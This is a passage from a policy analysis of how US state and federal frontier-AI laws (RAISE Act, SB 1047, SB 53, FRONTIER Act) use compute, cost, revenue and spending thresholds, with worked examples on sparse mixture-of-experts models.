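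New York's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that neither the law nor the state's announcement named any company or product that the law covers. A week after the portal opened, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

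Developers therefore have to decide for themselves whether they need to register by 1 January 2027. A large company whose only big model is sparse, with 6 × 10^25 operations performed and a dense-equivalent count of 6 × 10^26, has good grounds for not registering. If the office disagreed, it could impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing, after notice and a hearing. It could also collect the company's share of the office's running costs.

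## Does a compute-cost threshold bring efficient sparse models into coverage?

A sparse model can be powerful and still stay below 10^26 operations. New York's original RAISE Act considered compute cost as well as operations, but its main cost test applied only to models that had already passed 10^26 operations, so it could exempt models but not bring any into coverage. A separate clause on knowledge distillation did cover some models below 10^26, though a company with one cheap distilled model would still have had no duties.

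### The cost tests New York passed

New York State Senate print S6953-B, the version of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model made by applying knowledge distillation to a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million. The second kind had no minimum operation count of its own.

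Compute cost meant the cost of the computing used in "the final training run", priced at the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training began. The person training the model had to assess this cost reasonably. A company that owned its chips therefore had to price them as if it had rented them, and a private discount from a cloud provider did not change the compute cost.

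"Final training run" most naturally means the run that produced the model, not trials or abandoned attempts. The phrase is hard to apply to models trained in stages. Beam's pre-training took about 3.2 million chip-hours and its main reinforcement-learning run about 7.1 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $6.5 million for pre-training, $14 million for reinforcement learning, or $21 million for both. The act didn't specify which of these amounts would count as the compute cost.

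An earlier print from the New York State Senate, S6953-A, was clearer on this point because it counted all compute "used in training a model". It also treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little it cost. The $5 million test was in the definition of a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million on frontier models in total.

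The final print moved the $5 million test into the definition of a frontier model and left the $100 million total where it was. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still describes large developers by both amounts, but by then the difference didn't matter because every frontier model cost more than $5 million.

The move mainly helped companies that were already large developers, which under S6953-A would have needed a safety protocol for every cheap distilled model they released. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, commenting on his post about the bill, thought the move was important for outsiders, such as a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and then had an intern distil Llama 4 Behemoth for a few hundred dollars. But neither version of the bill would have covered that fund, because only spending on frontier models counted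 toward the $100 million total.

The $100 million total mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled, because a single model trained by the main route already cost more than that.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 had almost the same main test a year earlier. Its final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices. Its second route to coverage was through fine-tuning instead of distillation.

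| Bill version | Main test | Second route | Dollar floor on second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance | None | None |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | None |
| SB 1047, final | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Over $10 million |
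| RAISE Act, S6953-A | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Distilling a covered model | None |
| RAISE Act, S6953-B | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Distilling a covered model | Over $5 million |

The March 2024 version is the most relevant to sparse models because an efficient one could have qualified on performance alone. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), it covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations. But developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training. The comparison would also have become less clear over time, because the bill's author had agreed to remove the words "in 2024" from the definition.

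By June, the bill had been amended to remove the benchmark comparison and add the $100 million floor. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected to covering "only the most expensive and large-scale models", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A cost floor makes that problem slightly worse, because it can only exclude models that the operation count would otherwise cover.

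### "And" removes models, "or" adds them

If a law covers only models that pass both 10^26 operations and a compute-cost threshold, a model below 10^26 operations isn't covered, whatever it cost. The cost condition can only exempt models that passed 10^26 operations but cost too little to meet it.

When a rule joins its compute and cost conditions with "or", it covers any model that meets either one. Every model above 10^26 operations therefore remains covered, and the cost condition can add expensive models below that threshold. Both results follow from the wording, so changes in chip prices don't affect them.

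The table applies the three possible rules to DeepSeek-V3 and three invented models.

| Model | Operations | Compute cost | 10^26 alone | 10^26 and $100 million | 10^26 or $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Costly sparse model | 8 × 10^25 | $136 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Cheap model just over the line | 1.1 × 10^26 | $87 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
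| Very large model | 3 × 10^26 | $240 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Summaries of these bills don't always make clear whether the cost and compute thresholds are joined by "and" or "or". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) advises companies to check whether they exceed the "$100M / 10^26 FLOPs thresholds", where the slash could mean either. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* joins them with "AND" in capitals.

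The RAISE Act joined its main test and its distillation clause with "or", so the clause could cover a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends on how fast each chip works in practice and what an hour of its time costs:

cost = operations ÷ (operations per second × 3,600) × price per hour

Performing 10^26 operations takes 69 million H100 chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million. At 7 × 10^14 operations per second, about 35 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak, the same number of operations takes 40 million chip-hours and costs about $79 million.

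The number format can therefore decide the result of a cost test, even though it doesn't change the operation count. At the faster speed and $2 an hour, $100 million buys 1.26 × 10^26 operations. A test that requires a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million would exempt every model between 10^26 and 1.26 × 10^26 operations trained at that speed and price.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that training cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. This excludes earlier research and experiments. The model used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million at the same rate. At that rate, a rule that covered models above either 10^26 operations or $100 million would start to cover them at about 6 × 10^25 operations.

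The $170 million figure is somewhat high because the cost includes later training, while the operation count covers only pre-training and leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. Pre-training alone cost $5.328 million and took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, including those comparisons. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost $144 million, and an "or" test would start at about 7 × 10^25 operations.

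DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen well outside an "or" test, because its efficiency keeps both its operation count and its training cost low. Even at $12.29 per GPU-hour, near the top of the 2026 price range for an H100, its training would have cost only $34 million.

An "or" test would be more likely to add a sparse model like Llama 4 Behemoth. Its 5.2 × 10^25 operations would take about 36 million chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which would cost $72 million at $2 an hour. But *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index price of $3.06 an hour for the H100 in September 2024. If training had started then, it would have cost about $110 million.

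### The same sums at 2026 prices

Published hourly rental prices for the H100 vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found prices from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies, with Google's list price at about $11.06. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) reports that Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time in October. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) cites a market median near $3.39, and Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* reports $2.35 from earlier in the year.

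| H100 price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations at 4 × 10^14 per second | Cost at 7 × 10^14 per second |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38 (cheapest marketplace) | $96 million | $55 million |
| $2.35 (Rallies) | $163 million | $93 million |
| $3.39 (median cited by Narahari) | $235 million | $135 million |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | $415 million | $237 million |
| $11.06 (Google, list price) | $768 million | $439 million |

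At the median price, 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at either speed, so adding a cost test with "and" would exempt no model that reaches 10^26 operations. Adding it with "or" would cover smaller training runs than it did at $2, because at the slower speed and the median price, $100 million buys only about 4.3 × 10^25 operations.

The act didn't specify which chip's price to use, and the hourly price of a newer chip can be misleading because newer chips also do more work per hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for the group just before it, which includes the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

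If Nvidia's B200 sustains 9 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the chip market, reported that the B200's hourly price rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. The cost of 10^26 operations would therefore have risen from $71 million to $153 million. Because the act fixed the price at the start of training, the same model could have been exempt if training began in early March and covered if it began in late April.

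The older H200 was $1.80 an hour cheaper than the B200 in April, according to Tunguz. But it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so 10^26 operations on the H200 would still have cost about $219 million, more than on the B200.

### Why sparse training can cost more per operation

Mixture-of-experts training often has lower utilization than dense training, and customers pay for the chips' time even when the arithmetic units are waiting.

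Beam, for example, averaged only 18 percent utilization in pre-training. An H100 running at 18 percent of its 16-bit peak would need 156 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost $312 million at $2 an hour. At that rate, an "or" test would cover models trained with about 3.2 × 10^25 operations or more.

If DeepSeek had not overlapped communication with arithmetic, its cost per operation would have roughly doubled.

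Low hardware utilization raises the cost of training. If a law covers only models that exceed both 10^26 operations and a cost threshold, low utilization makes a sparse model above 10^26 operations more likely to be covered, but it can't bring in one below 10^26. If exceeding either threshold is enough, it can. Suppose two companies train identical sparse models with 5 × 10^25 operations on H100s at $2 an hour each. Training costs about $70 million at 40 percent utilization and $156 million at 18 percent. Only the second company is covered, although the models are equally capable.

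### The distillation clause

According to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, lawmakers included the distillation clause so that the act would still apply to a company like China's DeepSeek. DeepSeek had reportedly trained models on the output of larger ones.

DeepSeek-V3's estimated cost of $5.576 million would have put it 12 percent above the $5 million threshold, but that estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour. The same chip-hours would cost $4.5 million at Sarı's November 2026 median of $1.60, and $8.5 million at the September 2024 price of $3.06. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so the company would have had to use the US price of a similar chip.

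At DeepSeek's cost per operation, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the main threshold. No other part of the act could cover a model trained with so little compute.

The developer would also have had to decide which training to count. The clause referred to the compute cost "for such model", which suggests that the whole run counts. If "final training run" meant only the last stage, DeepSeek-V3's compute cost would have been about $10,000, because everything after pre-training and the long-text phases took 5,000 chip-hours.

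The clause also required the teacher model to have used more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million. V3's known teacher was one of DeepSeek's R1 models. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model and has published nothing to suggest that R1 came close to 10^26 operations. On those facts, the clause wouldn't have covered V3. It could have applied only if V3 had also learned from a much larger model, such as a leading American one.

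The definition of distillation was narrow. It had to be a "supervised learning technique", meaning that the student learns to imitate examples, so reinforcement learning where a teacher only scores the student's answers might not have counted. The student also had to have capabilities similar or equivalent to the teacher's. Zvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro model about this in 2025. It estimated that probably no existing model met both the capability condition and the $5 million floor, except possibly Claude Haiku. Its forecast was that about six companies besides the main frontier developers would pass $5 million by 2029. That forecast is only a chatbot's guess, but the narrow definition makes a small number plausible.

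Even a distilled model that met every condition might have created no duties for its developer. The act's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. If each model cost as much as DeepSeek-V3, a company that made only distilled models would have needed 18 of them to pass that threshold.

That weakens a common complaint about the governor's rewrite of the act. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that dropping the clause "let China off the hook", and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the rewrite removed requirements for future models from foreign companies like DeepSeek. The clause could have mattered for a company that spent heavily on distillation. But even before the rewrite, the act placed no duties on a company with DeepSeek-V3's published costs and no other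 frontier models.

### Is a sparse student "smaller"?

The clause also required the student to be "smaller" than its teacher. It is unclear whether the last section's sparse student, with 700 billion parameters but only 30 billion active, is smaller than its dense teacher, with 500 billion. Training the student on 20 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations and cost about $6.1 million at DeepSeek's rate. If the teacher was a covered model and the student matched its abilities, the student could avoid coverage only if it did not count as "smaller".

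In ordinary use, the student is the larger model. The act's definition of a model weight, which includes every expert's parameters, also supports this reading.

The clause's purpose favours counting active parameters. Lawmakers were worried about companies that get a frontier model's abilities without paying for frontier training, and this student performs a small fraction of the teacher's operations on each token. Counting total parameters would also have made the clause easy to avoid, because a developer could have added experts until the student was nominally larger than its teacher, with little effect on the operations per token.

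The student's developer would probably have had the better argument, because "smaller" normally refers to a model's total size and nothing in the act suggested another measure. The definition needed a different test, such as whether training the student took fewer operations than training the teacher.

The size condition was also hard to apply to closed models, because a company that trained on the answers of a competitor's model would often not know how many parameters that model had.

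### The case for and against cost tests

Supporters of the cost floors mainly wanted to reassure small developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) stressed that SB 1047 applied only to models costing over $100 million and that only new legislation could change the amount. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* made the same point to worried readers. When a trade group called the RAISE Act "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", Zvi replied that none of those startups would have to do anything.

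That was true, but the operation threshold already exempted most startups that couldn't spend $100 million. At recent prices, a startup that could pay for 10^26 operations could usually spend that much. The $100 million floor mattered mainly if computing became cheaper. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell from $139 million to $35 million, many more companies could pass the operation threshold, and the floor would exempt them until they reached about 2.9 × 10^26 operations.

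A cost threshold has a drawback in a law about dangerous models, because a model doesn't become safer when its training gets cheaper. A commenter on Zvi's post pointed out that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would escape the RAISE Act if it cost $99 million, and expected the loophole to grow as hardware improved.

California's legislative staff saw the same difficulty in SB 1047. The bill would have let a state agency change the operation threshold from 2027, but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation. The Assembly committee noted that legislators might have to act if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million. The $100 million minimum would also have limited the agency's ability to cover sparse models. At $139 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, every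 model trained with between 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 operations would still have been exempt.

Compute prices can also rise. Crosley describes H100 rentals dropping from $8 an hour to around $3 by December 2025. A few months later, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise. The number of operations a developer can buy before reaching a dollar threshold therefore changes for reasons unrelated to the models.

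Self-assessment adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a developer uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations on chips that each perform 7 × 10^14 per second, which takes about 44 million chip-hours. The cost is $70 million at Sarı's median, $103 million at Rallies' price and $148 million at the median Narahari cites. The lowest figure would be hard to defend, since Sarı's group includes older and slower chips like the A100. But the act named no price index, so two reasonable developers could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the same model was covered. The definition was generous, but the lack of an index made it less clear than Zvi suggested when he called it "as clear and generous as one could hope".

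Cost tests have the advantage of avoiding the argument about idle experts in sparse models, because chip-hours are the same whether someone counts active or total parameters. Chip-hours also partly reflect the memory that idle experts take up. To use this advantage, a law would have to cover models that meet either the compute test or the cost test, and set the cost threshold far below $100 million. A $5 million threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3 at $2 per chip-hour, along with many much less capable dense models.

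### Why New York dropped them

Governor Hochul gave no public reason for removing the cost tests in particular. Her signing memo, which DWT reproduces, mentions published safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, but not compute cost or distillation. Her general complaint about a lack of specificity may have been partly about the self-assessed cost.

New York seems to have dropped the cost tests because it replaced the bill's whole text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's law. The compromise kept several of New York's provisions but took its definition of covered models from California's law, which had no cost test.

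Industry pressure may have played a part. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that technology companies pressed their views aggressively and that this led Governor Hochul to soften the bill. One of Lapowsky's sources suspected that a political fund backed by AI investors had scared her. Her spokesperson said that campaign donations had no effect on her decisions.

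The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after she signed it. She signed the amendment on 27 March, so the cost tests may briefly have been law, though nobody appears to have applied them.

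## Do revenue and spending tests change which sparse models are covered?

New York replaced its compute-cost tests with a test of the developer's revenue, which California and Illinois also use. How much a developer earns or spends doesn't depend on how its models route tokens. But in all three states, and in the main federal bill, company tests of this kind apply only to developers that already have a model above 10^26 operations. They determine how many duties those developers have, and can't cover a rich company whose efficient sparse models all fall below that threshold.

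### The $500 million revenue test

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The New York State Senate text of the amended RAISE Act has the same test. Gross revenue is income before costs, and neither test limits it to income from AI.

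Because affiliates' revenue counts, a laboratory with $10 million in sales is a large developer if its parent company has $40 billion in revenue. Without this rule, a company could avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary that sells almost nothing. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion but has no customers is not a large developer, however big its models are.

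The test also lags behind a company's growth. If revenue rises from $40 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, the company does not become a large developer until 1 January 2028.

California legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The second change matters more for efficient sparse models, because those below the compute threshold would be excluded even if the revenue threshold were lower.

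### Duties for all frontier developers and for large ones

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model (ZwillGen for California; Davis Wright Tremaine for New York). They must also report critical safety incidents. Most other duties, including publishing a safety framework (Mayer Brown, 2025), apply only to large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three states.

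| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Critical safety incident report | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
| Published safety framework | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Filing with a state agency on ownership | Not required | Large only | Large only |
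| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Large only |

In California, a small developer's transparency report needs to include only contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

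An analysis from the California Legislature describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers. A small company with a sparse model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations still has to publish a brief description of the model and report serious incidents, but it seems to face none of those penalties for failing to do so.

According to Morrison Foerster, New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but California does not. A university that trained a sparse model with more than 10^26 operations could therefore have the basic duties in California but none in New York.

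### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. One cosponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same model test as the states, more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also gives no method for counting operations and doesn't mention experts or active parameters. The text prints the number as "10✖26", evidently a misprint for 10^26, since a threshold of 260 operations would cover practically every model ever trained.

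The bill divides developers above the compute threshold into three tiers.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual independent audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
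| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The bill joins the revenue and spending conditions with the word "both", so a company must satisfy each one. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion on AI but has no revenue stays in the lowest tier. PolicyRisk's short summary of the bill mentions only the revenue figures, which makes the upper tiers look much broader than they are.

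The amounts are totals for the company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. The large tier therefore requires average revenue of about $17 million a year and average AI spending of about $333 million a year. Among companies that have trained a model above the threshold, one with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. A software company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $50 million of it on AI would be large in the three states but not under the federal bill.

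The spending test is much broader than New York's old compute-cost test. It counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, and isn't limited to frontier models or final training runs. Salaries and failed experiments should therefore count. The bill also counts spending whether a company records it as an immediate expense or as an investment.

Shared facilities could still cause disputes. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a data centre and uses 30 percent of it for training and the rest to serve customers. The company is well above the threshold for large developers if the full cost counts, but falls below it if only the training share of $900 million counts.

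The FRONTIER Act's penalties also differ from those in California's law. Any frontier developer that breaks the transparency or incident rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

### Orders that can reach smaller models

Section 8 of the bill could affect sparse models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order suspending or restricting a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also apply to later models trained "in substantial part" on the first model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The bill sets no minimum operation count for those later models.

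If Commerce suspended a developer's teacher model, for example, the developer couldn't get around the order by training a sparse student on the teacher's outputs, even if that training took only 2.4 × 10^24 operations. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. It would not bind a competitor that had independently trained a student on the same outputs. The provision also would not impose regular reporting duties on developers of efficient distilled models.

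### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the operation threshold and the dollar amounts by regulation. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years but could not lower them.

That restriction conflicts with the bill's standard. The thresholds are supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If a new sparse design needed only 2 × 10^25 operations to do what used to take 2 × 10^26, that would be a reason to lower the threshold. But the Under Secretary could only leave it alone or raise it, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover the model.

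### Could states cover the models the bill leaves out?

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require. States could argue that the word "new" lets them keep existing duties, but the ban on enforcement suggests that the bill is meant to displace those duties. States could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

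The three areas refer to any "AI model", not only frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require safety reports on sparse models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, even though the federal bill wouldn't require them either.

The state's one good argument would be that the first two areas are limited to "catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. A model below 10^26 operations can't present such a risk under that definition, so a state law on its safety policies or audits might fall outside the ban. The argument doesn't apply to incident reporting, which the bill describes without using the term "catastrophic risk."

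### The June draft and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in early June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also used 10^26 operations as its model test, but even its basic duties had a revenue condition.

| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
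|---|---|---|---|
| Company test for basic duties | None | Over $50 million revenue in the preceding calendar year | None |
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year | Same as the states | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months |
| Higher tier | None | None | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months |
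| Effect on state laws | Not applicable | Three-year ban on laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Ban in three areas, with no end date |

Under the June draft, a laboratory that trained a sparse model with 5 × 10^26 operations would have had no duties as a frontier developer if it and its affiliates earned no more than $50 million a year. The July bill closed that gap by removing the revenue test from the lowest tier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

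The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its cosponsors, was pushing for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had passed committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

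In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) wrote on 1 December that she was updating the bill. Her version would give independent evaluators access inside the largest laboratories and let the government order corrective action or pause models. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a stronger bill to pass early in 2027, with narrower limits on state law.

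### Four developers and two models

Four hypothetical developers show how the model and company tests work together. Two are rich, each with $20 billion in annual revenue and $10 billion in annual AI spending. The other two are small, each with $10 million in revenue and $150 million in investor-funded spending.

Of four developers, one rich and one small each train a sparse model with 500 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The other two each train a more efficient sparse model, with 100 billion active parameters out of 1.5 trillion, on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations. None of the four has trained any other large model.

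| Developer | Operations | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, model just above the threshold | 1.1 × 10^26 | Basic and large-developer duties | Basic and large-developer duties | Duties of all three tiers |
| Small, model just above the threshold | 1.1 × 10^26 | Basic duties | None | Basic duties |
| Rich, efficient model | 2.4 × 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Small, efficient model | 2.4 × 10^25 | None | None | None |

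Changing the revenue or spending figure would not alter the last two rows, just as New York's main cost test couldn't add models below 10^26 operations. If the states lowered their $500 million threshold to one dollar, the small developer with the larger model would have more duties, but the two developers with efficient models would still have none.

Most duties would still not apply to the rich developer's efficient model even if the company also had a larger model above the threshold. The company would then be a large or very large developer, but the FRONTIER Act requires its safety framework to apply to "each frontier model" and requires transparency reports only for frontier models.

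The counting method matters more for a developer with high revenue. The efficient model's dense-equivalent count is 3.6 × 10^26 operations. If a regulator used that count, the high-revenue developer would go from having no duties to having all of them, while the small developer would take on only the basic duties.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A law could cover a rich developer's efficient model if it dropped the test based on the model itself. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose rules for the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. They suggest that a company's spending on AI research and development could decide whether the rules apply.

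They argue in part that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, as developers improve models in other ways. They also argue that many risks depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its weights and how it uses new models internally before release. A rule about one model's training addresses these practices only indirectly.

Like a cost test, a spending test avoids the question of whether idle experts count. A threshold of $1 billion a year in AI spending would cover both rich developers in the example, and the rules could apply to everything they train. A company that made its training ten times more efficient would stay covered as long as it spent the savings on more research.

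Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales might train only a small customer-service model, while a laboratory working on very advanced systems might have no sales. A revenue test would cover the supermarket chain but not the laboratory. A spending test would probably classify both correctly, although regulators would have to settle questions like the one in the data-centre example.

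The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, advised against relying on general measures of a developer's size, because these can miss small frontier companies and catch large ones that aren't at the frontier. It described training compute as the most attractive cost-based measure but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

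SB 53 does combine compute with revenue, but not in a way that makes up for what the operation count misses.

### Small developers of capable models

The main objection to using a revenue or spending test on its own is that a small developer could train a dangerous model and have no duties. Sparse models make this more plausible because they cost less to train. At DeepSeek-V3's published training cost of $5.6 million, $1 billion would pay for about 180 runs. Research and salaries cost much more than the training run, but a small company could produce a very capable model on a budget far below any of the thresholds discussed here.

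Supporters of a company test can reply that the largest spenders usually reach new abilities first. By the time a small company can match them, regulators and the larger companies should know more about the risks. This is a reasonable argument for dangers people can prepare for, such as software flaws that engineers can fix in advance. It is weaker for a model with published weights, because its developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

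A company test would impose no duties on a small developer with an efficient model, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't either. Replacing the operation count with a company test would add rich developers whose efficient models are below 10^26 operations, and would drop only small developers whose models are above it.

Legislators could cover both by joining the tests with "or", so that a developer would have duties if it trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI. That would cover three of the four developers. Covering the fourth would require a much lower operation threshold or a test of what the model can do.

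## Which existing sparse models cross the thresholds?

None of the recent open-weight sparse models in the table below comes close to the 10^26 threshold on the performed-operations count. The largest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, probably took about a fifth of that to train. On the dense-equivalent count, K3 and at least two others exceed the threshold. The models that probably exceed it on both counts are closed, and outsiders know much less about them.

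### Ten models counted both ways

DeepSeek published every input to the 6ND formula for its 2026 models. It trained V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash on more than 32 trillion tokens each. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token, according to DeepSeek.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot built K2.5 by extending its earlier model, Kimi K2, to handle images as well as text. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for the earlier model. AgentWiki puts K2's total parameters at 1.04 trillion and K2.5's additional training at 15 trillion tokens. The state laws count a developer's successive stages together, so K2.5's total is about 30.5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI seems to have added the stages too, because its estimate for K2.5 is 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and the second stage alone would come to only half of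 that.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a router that picks 16 of 896 experts. The model card lists 104 billion active parameters. Despite its similar name, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a separate family of open models. The largest has 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active parameters.

The counts for K3, K2-Horizon, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral Large 3 assume 32 trillion tokens, about what DeepSeek used. The dense-equivalent count for Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max assumes the same number. A dash marks a number that the count doesn't use.

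| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Performed-operations count | Dense-equivalent count | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
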